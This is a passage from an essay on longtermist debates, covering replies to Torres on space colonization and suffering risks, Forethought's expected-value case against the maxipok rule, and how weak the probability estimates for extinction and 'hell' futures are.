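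*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, accepts that suffering risks belong in the discussion but rejects nearly all the rest of Torres's argument. It traces human aggression to natural selection and argues that minds that could copy themselves at will, with no genes to pass on and plenty of room, would have little reason to be aggressive. Torres had also imagined weapons that could destroy a galaxy. The reply argues that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy, and that the destruction would take at least ten million years, which would give the enemy time to prepare.

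The reply's strongest point is about distance. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years between neighbouring stars, and ancient empires coped with delays of years. The delays become long enough to support Torres's scenario only across a whole galaxy or beyond. A colony on Mars is no more likely to produce a new and hostile species than the Earth is. If fear of future conflict justified keeping people off Mars, it would also seem to justify repressive control of everyone on Earth.

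The reply is less convincing on motives. People fight over ideology as well as territory, and the reply's main answer to this is that Torres bears the burden of proof. But someone deciding whether to take an irreversible risk might reasonably place that burden on the colonists. Another claim in the reply is that happy simulations would make up for miserable ones even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. This is false of any theory on which happiness cannot outweigh extreme suffering, and those theories are the most likely to lead someone to agree with Torres.

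Staying on Earth also has drawbacks. According to the reply, wild animals would go on suffering there after humanity died out, and natural disasters would end humanity long before the planet became uninhabitable. Torres has given a reason to settle the solar system before anywhere further away, and to agree on rules first, but little reason to stay on Earth forever.

### Futures that are merely worse than they could be

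People who think survival is probably good have also criticized maxipok. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduced Forethought's essays on better futures, MacAskill (2025) claimed that even if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could have. Forethought's 2026 paper uses this claim to argue directly against maxipok.

Its main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could build a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. It would also make authoritarian control permanent, which would reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a future without the government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because a future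 worth 95 is still OK.

Forethought divides the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with *b* for doing nothing and *x* for the action. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the change in expected value is

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

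For the world government this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = −4. The government gains one point by preventing catastrophe and loses five by making the surviving future worse.

The formula omits the effect of making a catastrophe less bad, which is the whole purpose of policy B. If *C* is the expected value of the future given a catastrophe, *K*<sub>b</sub> in the first part becomes *K*<sub>b</sub> − *C*<sub>b</sub>, and the sum needs a third part, (1 − *P*<sub>x</sub>)(*C*<sub>x</sub> − *C*<sub>b</sub>). A catastrophe is worth −50 on average under policy A, because one in twenty is a hell, and about −4.5 under B. Switching from A to B loses 3 points by making catastrophe more likely and gains 10 by making it less bad, for the same net gain of 7.

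The risk of hell can also change whether the world government is worth having. Suppose the government would not reduce the value of an ordinary future, but had a small chance of becoming a hell worth −1,000. A chance of about one in 1,100 would cancel the benefit of removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

Maxipok would work well if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption that Forethought calls Dichotomy. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best path. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others wasting it, so the total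 value could lie anywhere between worthless and excellent.

Even if futures did fall into two groups, a bad group containing both extinction and hell would be a poor guide to policy. Dichotomy supports maxipok only if outcomes within each group differ little in value compared with the difference between the groups. In the two-policy example, extinction is 100 points below flourishing but 1,000 points above hell.

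One defence of maxipok is that only extinction has permanent effects, since every tyranny eventually falls. Forethought points out that this would support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that civilisation survives. That rule would count a hell as a success for as long as it lasted. Forethought also doubts that every tyranny must fall, because an AI that enforced a regime could keep copies of itself to check that its goals had not changed. A dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years might use those years to secure another twenty, and obtain such an AI in that time.

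Commenters on *Against Maxipok* thought Forethought had chosen too strong a version of the rule. One wrote that a heuristic cannot be true or false, only more or less useful than the alternatives, and that showing it sometimes fails does not identify a better one. The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent mistakes might leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent.

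That advantage would largely remain after an amendment to cover hell. Governments that disagree about the ideal society might still agree that nobody should torture people forever. They would have more trouble agreeing how much extra risk of extinction to accept to prevent it, because they would have to compare how bad the two outcomes are and estimate the probabilities involved.

### What the probabilities rest on

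Estimates of extinction from natural causes have at least some evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids, and Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has already survived, that the species can expect to last another 87,000 if natural threats are the only danger. There is no record of past hells from which to estimate how often they occur, and no civilisation has ever been able to create one.

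Few published figures separate hell from extinction, and the closest ones measure something else. Stafforini's 10 per cent, for example, is the probability of a future with more suffering than happiness, which might be only slightly worse than extinction. Forethought considers permanent lock-in of values or institutions this century at least as likely as extinction, but that includes good institutions as well as terrible ones. It expects that a few future agents might try to create as much badness as possible and that they would be much rarer than those trying to do good, but it doesn't say how rare. The arguments that hell is a narrow target and that many routes lead to astronomical suffering help people think about the question, but neither provides a numerical estimate.

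The 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent chances of hell in the example are also invented, and the choice between the policies depends on them. If policy B's chance of hell stays at 0.1 per cent and A's chance of flourishing stays at 80 per cent, A becomes the better policy when its chance of hell is below 0.3 per cent. No existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish 0.3 per cent from 1 per cent, or from one in a million.
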